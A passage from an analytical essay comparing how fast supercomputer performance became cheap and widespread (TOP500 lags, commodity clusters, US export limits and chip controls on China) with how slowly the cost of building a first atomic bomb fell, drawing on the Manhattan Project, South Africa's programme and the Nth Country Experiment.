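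However, turnover was already low before the AI boom. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* described the turnover of November 2019 as one of the lowest in the list's history, and TOP500 (2020) reported a record low a year later. Competition for chips cannot explain those lists, because the large rise in AI spending came afterwards. It seems more likely that AI buyers made an existing slowdown worse. It is hard to tell how much worse, since a laboratory may keep its old computer because it can't get chips, because chips are expensive, or because a new machine would not be enough of an improvement.

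### One chip and the Earth Simulator

The 500th-fastest supercomputer is still expensive. A researcher with a much smaller budget might ask when a single processor will match a machine that was once the world's fastest.

LineShine has 13,789,440 cores (the separate calculating units in a processor). Each chip has 304 cores, so the machine has 45,360 chips, and its Linpack score works out to about 48 teraflop/s per chip. That is about a third more than the 35.86 teraflop/s of the whole Earth Simulator in 2002. Nvidia's GH200, which joins an ordinary processor to an AI accelerator, does about as well as a LineShine chip. KAIROS, a University of Toulouse machine that ranked 445th in June 2026, reaches 3.05 petaflop/s. Its core count implies that it has 64 GH200s, which works out to about 48 teraflop/s each. KAIROS uses 46 kilowatts of electricity, and LineShine uses 42,220.

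Chips this fast are only a few years old, so a single chip took about twenty years, or a little more, to match the Earth Simulator. The No. 500 spot on the list took only about nine years, passing the Earth Simulator's 35.86 teraflop/s around 2011 if we apply eWeek's growth rates to the entry level of June 2005. The affordability formula would lead us to expect the longer wait for a single chip, since a buyer with a smaller budget has to wait for prices to fall further. A supercomputer centre can also make up for slow chips by buying more of them.

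The comparison depends on using Linpack speeds for both machines. Each LineShine chip has a peak speed of about 60 teraflop/s, and comparing that with the Earth Simulator's Linpack speed would make the chip look 1.7 times as fast instead of 1.35 times. Mixing the two measures could also put the date of overtaking too early. A chip with a peak of 40 teraflop/s that achieved 60% of it on Linpack would seem to have passed the Earth Simulator while running Linpack at only 24 teraflop/s.

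Linpack may also flatter the modern chip, since it gives the Earth Simulator little credit for its fast memory.

### What Linpack leaves out

The TOP500 editors also publish results for the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG), which depends much more than Linpack on how quickly a machine can fetch data from memory. The two tests can rank machines very differently. In June 2018 China's Sunway TaihuLight was almost nine times as fast as the K computer on Linpack, but the seven-year-old K computer was faster on HPCG, at 0.60 petaflop/s to 0.48. Fugaku, a 2020 machine, ranks ninth on Linpack and third on HPCG. For work that depends heavily on memory speed, an old machine can stay near the leading edge much longer than its Linpack rank suggests.

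AI work differs from Linpack in the other direction, because AI developers mostly use low-precision numbers of 16 or even 8 bits, which recent accelerators are designed to handle very quickly. The editors publish another test, HPL-MxP, in which a machine does most of the calculation in low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. In the June 2026 results, El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflop/s, and LineShine is fourth with 7.9. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built with Nvidia's AI chips, ranks only 21st on Linpack at 0.135 exaflop/s but scores 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, about 24 times as much. A lag measured in Linpack speed may therefore be a poor guide to how long an AI developer has to wait.

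The list also leaves out machines whose owners never submit a result. The editors have gathered entries by sending a questionnaire to computing experts, scientists and manufacturers (TOP500, 2008), and nobody has to answer it. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as machines that "happened to submit benchmark results".

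The effect is clearest for China. In November 2019 China had 227 machines on the list, more than any other country, although most belonged to internet and cloud companies, according to HPCwire (2019). The Next Platform complained that many had little to do with supercomputing. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that China had 18 by November 2026. Chinese centres and companies have stopped reporting most of their fast computers; they have surely not lost nine-tenths of them in seven years. LineShine had never been listed before it took first place in June 2026. Some of the unlisted machines are probably home-built, as LineShine is.

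This probably distorts the lag. The Chinese cloud machines raised the entry level until 2019, so No. 500 may have reached a petaflop/s earlier than it would have on a list of scientific computers alone. Once new Chinese entries became rare, the entry level rose more slowly than the world's stock of fast computers. Part of the slowdown since 2019 is therefore probably due to a change in who submits.

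Most of the largest AI clusters are missing as well. ITPro reports that the two biggest sites Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have computing power equal to about 2.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and neither is in the top ten. Their owners would gain little from running Linpack, which would interrupt paying work. Microsoft, however, submitted Eagle, a cloud system built with H100 chips, which ranks seventh at 561 petaflop/s.

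To test roughly how much the missing machines matter, suppose that there were 400 unlisted machines faster than the present No. 100, which scores 22.74 petaflop/s, and that none was faster than LineShine. If their owners submitted them all, No. 100 would become No. 500, and the ratio would fall from 770 to about 97, lower than in 1993. The lag would change much less, from 15 years to about 13, because the first No. 1 to exceed 22.74 petaflop/s was China's Tianhe-2, in June 2013, which R&D World (2015) lists at 33.86 petaflop/s. The lag would be longer if an unlisted machine had reached 22.74 petaflop/s before Tianhe-2 did. The ratio therefore depends heavily on who submits results, but the lag would still be well above the 8 years of the 1990s even if a very large number of machines were missing.

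## Commodity clusters and the export limits they overtook

Matching the speed of older supercomputers became cheaper partly because builders began linking ordinary computers into *clusters*, which work on one problem together over a network. Each computer in a cluster has its own processor and memory, does its share of the calculation, and sends the others the results they need. Until the mid-1990s, scientists who needed supercomputer speeds depended on purpose-built machines costing millions or tens of millions of dollars, according to the Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*.

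Clusters are cheap because ordinary customers have already paid to develop the parts. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, put the cost of developing and manufacturing a competitive processor in the billions of dollars. Only the markets for personal computers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) were big enough to repay that. *Beowulf* (Ridge, Becker and colleagues) reported that the personal computer market was about a hundred times the size of the workstation market, and that the speed of personal computer processors had more than doubled in each of the previous four years.

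### Beowulf and System X

The Beowulf project at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center aimed to sustain more than 1 gigaflop/s on real scientific programs for less than $50,000, according to HPCwire's *Beowulf* (2016). Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built the first machine in 1994 from 16 Intel 486-class processors and Ethernet, the standard office network. It cost about $40,000, according to a Wired News report that the blogger Dempsey quotes. Fun in Space's *Beowulf and the Death of Bespoke*, a set of online course notes, gives its Linpack speed as 74 megaflop/s, which would be far below the project's target.

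A later cluster sustained more than 1 gigaflop/s in 1996, and another with 120 processors reached 10 gigaflop/s in 1997, according to the Computer History Museum. HPCwire's *Building an HPC Linux Cluster Has Gotten Simpler, Beowulf Leader Says* (2008) credits the Beowulf project with showing that $50,000 of commodity hardware could equal a $1 million Cray.

A cluster was an even better bargain for many scientists, because they had to share the Cray. A Cray C-90 had a peak speed of 16 gigaflop/s, but most of its users ran on a single processor with a peak of 1 gigaflop/s. A scientist with a private cluster could therefore get as much computing as a typical C-90 user.

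In 2003 Virginia Tech used the same method to build System X from 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 desktop computers for about $5 million. It ranked third on that November's TOP500 list at 10.28 teraflop/s. That is about $500,000 per teraflop/s, compared with roughly $10 million for the Earth Simulator, which still ranked first. Newer parts explain some of this gap, but the Earth Simulator was only about a year and a half older. Much of the remaining difference paid for its fast memory and the connections between its processors.

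### What clusters did badly

Goodman and colleagues classified programs by *granularity*, the amount of calculation a processor does relative to the data it exchanges with other processors. How long an exchange takes depends on the network's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and latency (the delay before a message arrives). In 1995, cluster networks were 10 to 100 times worse on both measures than the connections inside purpose-built machines.

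Suppose that a program takes *T* seconds on one computer, and that *n* computers split the work equally but also spend *c* seconds exchanging data. Then

*speed-up = T / (T/n + c)*

If *T* is 16 seconds and there are 16 computers, each does one second of calculation. If a purpose-built connection completes the exchange in 0.05 seconds, the program runs about 15 times as fast as on one computer. On a network 50 times slower, the exchange takes 2.5 seconds and the program runs only 4.6 times as fast. With 64 computers, the speed-up rises to 53 on the fast connection but only to 5.8 on the slow one, where the exchange takes up almost all the running time.

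Weather forecasting is a typical example of work that suits clusters badly. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each processor some of them. At every time step, each block needs the latest wind, pressure and temperature from the edges of its neighbours, so no processor can get ahead of the others. Goodman and colleagues reported that clusters were not competitive for weather prediction, shallow-water modelling, or solving some large systems of equations with mostly zero coefficients.

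By contrast, ray tracing (computing an image by following rays of light) and much image analysis can be split into independent pieces, so *c* is close to zero and a cluster is about as good as any machine with the same total speed. Some studies had found that clusters of up to about 16 workstations matched more tightly connected machines on many programs.

Programmers could reduce the time lost waiting for messages by writing programs that kept calculating while they were in transit. Ridge and colleagues admitted that this was significantly harder than ordinary programming, but thought it tolerable because many users had already done it on earlier parallel machines. Networks also improved. Clusters were therefore limited, but only for particular programs at particular dates.

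### When can a government control a computer?

The US government restricted computer exports during the Cold War to slow other countries' work on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and military design. Clusters made this much harder, because a buyer could assemble a fast machine from unrestricted parts. Goodman and colleagues proposed a test of whether an export limit still made sense.

The test starts from three premises. Some important military problems require fast computers. Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military means to work on those problems. The computers are *controllable*, meaning that governments and sellers can track and restrict them at a tolerable cost. An export limit has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and the government can't enforce it if the third is false.

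To apply the test, the study rated both computers and military uses in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which regulators calculated from a machine's hardware without running it. The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that sellers cannot keep track of, or of the fastest that a country of concern already has from sources outside the controls, whichever is higher. The study then listed military uses by the minimum speed each one needs. A threshold makes sense only if it is above the floor and below the speed that some important use needs.

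Whether exports of a computer can be controlled depends on ordinary commercial facts. Sellers' estimates of how many installed machines would be too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand of its Challenge machines, many through dealers. A buyer could get an entry-level model below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and later add processors until the machine was worth over a million dollars, without a visit from the maker. The study treated a model like this as uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when second-hand machines would be easy to find.

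In mid-1995 the study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have been enforceable and would have covered both groups. But the study projected that the floor would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which no enforceable limit would cover either group.

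New uses that need faster machines can reopen the gap, but better algorithms lower the speed that an old use needs. Designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. That speed was already far below the floor in 1995.

*Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, argued that the Stanford study lacked the evidence to call these computers uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern would use them. The first criticism looks weaker in hindsight because, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration noted, the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The second criticism was fair. For a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing,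 National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked the US security agencies which countries could productively use fast computers and for which purposes, but received few answers. They concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

The 1995 study mostly left clusters out when it set the floor for the export limit. A cluster is less useful than a single machine with the same rating, so raising the limit to match the best cluster would also have allowed exports of more useful machines. This argument is reasonable for weather prediction, but not for problems that split into independent pieces. For those problems, a foreign laboratory with a cluster already had the computing power that the limit was supposed to deny it.

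### The US threshold, 1991 to 2006

In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed to define a supercomputer as any machine faster than 160 megaflop/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1. The export limits it later adopted rose quickly. From 1996 they varied by group of countries, and the table shows the limits for "tier 3", which included China, Russia and India.

| Announced or adopted | Licence needed above |
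|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS (general definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (general definition) |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
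| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflop/s (a new measure) |

From 1991 to 2002 the export limit rose about 970-fold, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. The speed of No. 500 on the TOP500 list grew at almost exactly the same rate in the 1990s. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the early limits applied more widely, but their similarity suggests that the government was following the market more than any list of military uses.

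The export limit lagged behind commodity computers, as an Apple desktop showed in 1999. A law that Congress passed in 1997 required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and an increase in that level took effect only six months after the President reported it to Congress. President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999. At the end of August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS. The notification rule covered the G4 until the new level took effect early in 2000, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the US government had classed as a weapon.

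GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials chose the August 2000 limit. They expected computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit just above that, at 28,000. But in May 1999, when the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was still 7,000, the Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts.

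GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to single machines and could not stop anyone from linking many smaller ones. This is right about hardware, but a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS might do much less useful work than a single machine with the same rating. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data by hand.

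GAO also did not show that the lost control mattered much. The 1998 study had found 172 military uses running on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 decision freed for civilian buyers. But according to the study, a program that had run on a machine of a certain speed did not necessarily need one that fast.

Controls on single machines sometimes worked even after a buyer had evaded them. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and it came back to the United States that November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and after two years of negotiation agreed to move them to a commercial centre. Inspectors could not demand the return of a cluster of ordinary personal computers in the same way, because exporting them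 was legal.

The United States also changed how it measured computers. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, approved a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more, and it multiplies a vector processor's speed by 0.9 and an ordinary processor's by 0.3. The Commerce Department adopted it in April 2006. With that lower weight, a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflop/s before its exporter needed a licence. This made the limit less sensitive to improvements in commodity parts, but it did not prevent anyone from combining them.

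### From machines to chips

A government that cannot stop people assembling parts might restrict the parts instead. In 2003 the United States removed most controls on general-purpose processors but kept them for certain countries and military buyers. In 2015, however, the Commerce Department refused Intel licences to supply chips for upgrading China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, because it believed that the Chinese supercomputing centres had used such machines in work on nuclear explosives.

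China replaced the missing parts with its own. Its engineers upgraded Tianhe-2 with a Chinese accelerator, and the faster version appeared on the TOP500 list in 2018, so the refusal may have delayed that project by about three years. Another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, had already taken first place in June 2016 with a Chinese processor, about a year after the refusal. That is too short a time to design a processor and build a computer around it, so China must have been working on a substitute before it lost access to Intel's chips.

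India had done something similar on a smaller scale. It imported a Cray in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept most scientists away from it. Indian engineers then combined 64 commercial processors into the Param 8600, introduced in 1992 with a peak of 1.5 gigaflop/s. More than 30 Param systems later went into use in India and in countries including Canada, Germany and Russia. Unlike LineShine, Param relied on foreign chips that anyone could buy.

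In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department was targeting AI as well as supercomputing, since the best AI chips come from very few suppliers. The original rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both their speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips for China that were just as fast but had slower connections, which made them worse mainly for work that many chips do together. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate condition, so these chips also needed licences.

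Policy has since both tightened and loosened. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but within months it agreed to allow sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licence applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default as before.

### What LineShine shows about denial

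China's LineShine uses domestic processors, a domestic network and no accelerators, so chip controls did not keep China from building the fastest listed supercomputer. It also leads the memory-heavy HPCG test, at 22.00 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.41, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That lead suggests the design is not good only at Linpack.

The controls may still have delayed China or made its computing more expensive, but the TOP500 list gives only a rough idea of the delay. America's Frontier passed an exaflop/s on Linpack in 2022, and LineShine became the first listed Chinese machine to do so four years later. Chinese centres have submitted few results in recent years, so an unlisted machine may have reached that speed sooner. The delay was therefore probably at most four years, and some of it might have happened without the controls.

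The cost in electricity is easier to estimate. On Linpack, LineShine achieves 52.07 gigaflop/s per watt and El Capitan 60.94, so LineShine uses about 17% more electricity for the same work. At LineShine's speed, the difference is about 6 megawatts, or roughly $5 million a year if electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small for a machine of this size. It probably cost more to design a processor and a network without the huge sales that normally pay for them, although China may be able to use the same processor elsewhere.

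LineShine is much less efficient than El Capitan at the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use. It is less than half as fast on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP, and if each machine draws the same power on that test as on Linpack, it uses about three times as much electricity per operation. But we can't attribute all of this difference to the export controls. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) mentions the chip bans as a possible reason for the design, but notes that Japan's Fugaku, whose builders faced no ban, has no accelerators either.

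Under the 1995 test, the floor for conventional supercomputing includes whatever a country of concern makes for itself, so in China it is now at least 2.198 exaflop/s. An American export limit cannot keep that level of computing from a Chinese weapons laboratory if the government gives it time on LineShine. A limit could still raise costs for a smaller institute that has no access to LineShine and has to buy its own computers.

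The test gives no such clear answer for AI, because AI developers need very large numbers of chips. The world's installed AI computing capacity exceeds that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. Even if each of LineShine's 45,360 processors counted as an H100, which is generous for low-precision work, the machine would have about 0.3% of that capacity. How well China can replace imported AI chips depends mostly on how many good ones its factories can make each year and at what price, and one fast supercomputer is weak evidence about either.

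## What the first atomic bombs cost, and what later ones cost

Nobody openly sells plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, so bomb builders cannot rely on commodity parts as the builders of computer clusters did. Each state has generally had to build its own plants to make one or the other, and those plants accounted for most of the cost of the first atomic bombs.

### Where the first $2 billion went

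The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. A study by Brookings, a Washington research institute, took its breakdown of this spending from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or item | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
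| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

The Manhattan Project's total cost in today's money depends on the price index. Consumer prices rose about 17-fold between 1944, the year of heaviest spending, and 2023, which makes the total about $33 billion in 2023 dollars, roughly 46 times the price of El Capitan. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* gives $27 billion. Brookings used an index that rose faster than consumer prices, and its total of $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars would be about $42 billion in 2023 dollars.

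The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, points out that about 80% of the money went to plants for producing fissile material, although popular histories dwell on Los Alamos. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have produced a bomb. Wellerstein explains Germany's failure to build a bomb the same way. German scientists were behind on several points, but not hopelessly, and Germany never came close to turning what they knew into industrial production.

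About 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending was listed as "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs, and the rest went on operations. Brookings divides its total up to August 1945 by the four bombs the project had made and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is a poor guide to what a fifth bomb would have cost, because the factories were already built. According to Wellerstein, nobody kept records that would show the cost of one more bomb.

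The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. The total is much higher than the peak because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford lost about 20% of their workers each month. Los Alamos and its related sites never employed more than a couple of thousand people at a time.

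### Paying for several routes at once

In 1942 nobody knew which way of making fissile material would work, so the project paid for several. It built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different method, for $512 million, $478 million and $16 million. It built the Hanford reactors to make plutonium. It also paid for heavy water plants in case a material it had chosen for the reactors proved unsuitable, but used little of the heavy water they made.

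We can estimate from the accounts what this uncertainty cost. If the managers had known that a plutonium bomb would work, they could have skipped the three enrichment plants and saved up to 53% of the total. Relying on uranium instead, without Hanford and the heavy water plants, would have saved about 22%. Both figures are rough because the sites shared staff and research. With only one of the two routes, the United States would have had fewer bombs in August 1945.

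Haste also raised the cost. The project spent $939 million in 1944, about half of its total through the end of 1945, according to monthly accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article on staffing. Wellerstein writes that General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, rejected a proposal to make several bombs from the uranium meant for one, because the change would have taken time. A peacetime government with the same uranium would probably have accepted the delay.

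### Six later programmes

The table compares the Manhattan Project with six later programmes. A dash means that the figure is unknown or too uncertain to compare.

| Programme | From start to first device | Cost | People | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 to July 1945: 3 years | $1.89 billion | 125,000 at peak, about 485,000 in all | Good; detailed accounts by site |
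| Soviet Union | August 1945 (full effort) to August 1949: 4 years | – | About 600,000 in all | Good on dates; the staffing figure is second-hand |
| Britain | January 1947 to October 1952: nearly 6 years | – | – | Good on dates |
| China | 1955 to October 1964: nearly 10 years | – | – | Fair on dates |
| South Africa | 1971 to November 1979: over 8 years | Under 680 million rand | 400 at peak, about 1,000 in all | Fair; insiders' statements, partly checked by inspectors |
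| Pakistan | 1972 to May 1998 (first tests): 26 years | – | – | Poor; it could probably have assembled a device about ten years before the tests |
| North Korea | 1986 (reactor starts) to October 2006 (first test): about 20 years | – | – | Poor; even the starting date is a matter of judgement |

None of the six built a bomb as fast as the United States, although all of them knew that it was possible. Britain needed nearly six years even though it had taken part in the Manhattan Project. The comparison is a little unfair to the followers because the American project was a wartime emergency with almost unlimited money. Most followers spent less each year and took longer, so their longer programmes did not necessarily cost more.

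The Soviet case shows why the time needed to build a first bomb did not fall much. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, most notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists built a near copy, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a page on the history site atomicarchive.com. But they still had to make the plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum, they achieved their first chain reaction in December 1946, and trouble producing plutonium and enriched uranium then delayed them until a production reactor worked satisfactorily in autumn 1948. They tested the bomb less than a year later.

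The Soviet project also shows that a country that builds the bomb later can still spend heavily. Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 people, more than the American wartime total and a similar share of the population. A cost in roubles would mean little even if we had a reliable one, because the Soviet state set wages and prices and could force people to work on the project.

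### South Africa's small programme

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, so more is known about its costs than about those of most other countries that built the bomb later. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, after the government had dismantled the weapons, and invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear materials.

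In 1971 the South African government approved research on nuclear explosives, officially for mining. The aim changed to deterrence later in the decade, and in 1979 the government gave the job of building weapons to Armscor, the state arms company. According to David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security, Armscor's weapons work had an annual operating budget of about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million by the end of the decade. New buildings cost another 36 million. The weapons work employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, only about 20 of whom built the devices, and 300 people by 1989.

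These figures leave out the enrichment plant, which began full operation in March 1977 and made the highly enriched uranium for the weapons. The plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, and it gave engineers experience for a much larger commercial plant. How much of its cost to count toward the bomb is therefore a judgment. Counting all of it is reasonable if South Africa would not have built the plant without wanting a bomb, but the country mined a lot of uranium and had a commercial reason to enrich it.

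Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the exchange rate of the time. He did not say how much of this was for enrichment, but Albright's figures allow a rough estimate. If the annual weapons budget rose steadily from 10 million rand to about 22 million over the 1980s, it totalled around 160 million, and the new buildings bring that to roughly 200 million. That leaves up to 480 million, or about 70% of the total, for everything else, presumably mostly enriched uranium. In the Manhattan Project, Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84% of the cost.

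Stumpf's $200 million understates the programme's cost because he converted the whole sum at the 1995 rate of about 3.5 rand to the dollar. In the early 1980s a rand was worth roughly a dollar. At the exchange rates that applied when the government spent the money, 680 million rand comes to between $400 million and $500 million, or about $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2023 dollars. South Africa therefore spent around a twenty-fifth of what the Manhattan Project had cost. Stumpf's conversion would put the share at about an eightieth.

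Even the higher figure is probably too low. South Africa began building the enrichment plant in 1971, so a ten-year total for the weapons programme may leave out much of the plant's construction. The country already had a civilian nuclear industry, which had sent staff to train in Europe and the United States and had obtained a research reactor from the Americans in the 1960s. It already had the Buccaneer bombers that were to carry the weapons, too. A country without reactors, engineers or suitable aircraft would have to pay for them. The Brookings figures for the American programme similarly leave out $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the air force spent on adapting bombers and training their crews.

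Outsiders also cannot check Stumpf's total. He had a stake in a low figure, because he cited it as evidence that cost does not stop a reasonably advanced industrial country from building simple weapons. The figure may still be right, but we'd want to see the accounts. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that the IAEA lost most of the day-to-day records of its 1993 visits, and that a clerk destroyed some of the rest in 2009. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was on the inspection team and relies partly on his memory. The South African government destroyed its last documents on nuclear policy on the day of de Klerk's announcement, according to Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

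Staffing estimates also differ. Barletta and Ellington report about 400 people at the programme's peak and about 1,000 over its life, while Albright reports a peak of 300. Barletta and Ellington's count may include scientists outside Armscor. Neither source seems to include the people who ran the enrichment plant, and in the Manhattan Project the production sites employed far more people than the design laboratory.

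South Africa's programme was cheap partly because its goals were modest. It completed six devices of one simple design, at less than one a year, and never tested any of them. The government capped the number at seven in 1985. When Armscor considered building a test facility for a more advanced design for about 12 million rand, an official thought the cost considerable and perhaps prohibitive.

Accounts also differ on how good the weapons were. Albright describes highly reliable devices that took a long time to perfect because Armscor's safety and reliability standards were so strict. Kelley writes that a serious safety defect left the programme without a usable device from 1982 to 1988. Both agree that most of the usable weapons came at the end of the 1980s. If the aim was a weapon that the air force could safely carry, South Africa took about 16 years from 1971, twice as long as the table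 suggests.

If South Africa's cost really was a twenty-fifth of the American one, the price of a first bomb fell by a factor of about 1.1 a year between 1945 and 1979, compared with about 1.5 a year for a given supercomputer speed. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Manhattan Project built far more production capacity than South Africa did, and much of South Africa's saving came from its simpler aim. But the comparison suggests that bombs get cheaper slowly, and mostly through savings that a follower can make only once.

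### What a follower saves, and what it doesn't

A government that builds a bomb later saves money first because it already knows that one can work. The scientists at Los Alamos were not sure that a bomb was possible, so they had to investigate several designs, and their government had to decide how much to risk on a project that might produce nothing. A later government can put all its money into a method that someone else has shown to work.

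That allows the second saving, which comes from choosing a single route. Judging by the Manhattan Project's accounts, this appears to be the largest saving, at up to half the total. South Africa dropped its plutonium reactor project in 1969, partly because it was taking resources from enrichment, and then relied on one enrichment method. The risk is that a country with one plant has no fallback. An accident shut the South African plant in August 1979, and it did not produce highly enriched uranium again until July 1981.

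Followers can also use published science without paying for the research. Wellerstein notes that physicists around the world already understood the basic physics before 1945. The official American account of the project, published that year, left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how that had been harder to get. Followers later had a much larger civilian literature to read. According to Nautilus, a lot of it became available in the 1950s through President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread non-military nuclear technology.

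Spies and foreign suppliers can provide some of what the open literature lacks, but the savings depend on what they provide. A stolen bomb design replaces work that took only about 4% of the American budget, or 8% including all other research, while stolen production technology replaces some of the work that took about 80%. Kelley describes how Pakistan benefited from the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who stole enrichment technology from the Netherlands in 1974 and then built a network of mostly European suppliers for the parts and materials that Pakistan could not make. A Soviet spy who copied the plans of the bomb saved his country a good deal of time and uncertainty, but probably less money than Khan saved Pakistan.

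Followers also avoid the cost of wartime haste. They can wait until one step works before paying for the next, and they don't need to hire 125,000 people in under two years. Secrecy reduces the saving. South Africa kept its programme so secret that its engineers had to make many components themselves, and international sanctions made parts harder to buy. When the engineers could not import a seal for the enrichment plant, they had to develop their own.

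A follower still has to make the fissile material. South Africa's engineers finished a full-scale device in 1977, but the enrichment plant did not produce enough uranium for one until the second half of 1979. Albright observes that weapon development has outpaced material production in other countries' programmes too, as it did in the Soviet Union. Cheaper enrichment would have helped both countries much more than a cheaper design, which is why the spread of centrifuges affects who can build a bomb.

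Followers also have to train their own experts. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of the knowledge needed to design weapons is tacit, meaning that it lies in people's skills and judgement rather than in documents. A new team therefore has to rediscover part of what an earlier team knew, even if it has that team's documents. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell this knowledge to Libya, North Korea or Pakistan. Physics Today reports that there was no mass exodus to such states, although many of the scientists moved to the West. So far, followers have hired experts who already have these skills less often than one might expect.

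### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, hired physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb, to find out how far a newcomer could get using only public information. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country problem", the question of who would be next to get nuclear weapons after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the declassified documents.

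David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished their doctorates when they began. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The rules required a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that, even in small numbers, would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations. The physicists could use only unclassified publications, but had access to the laboratory's computers and some technical support. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track.

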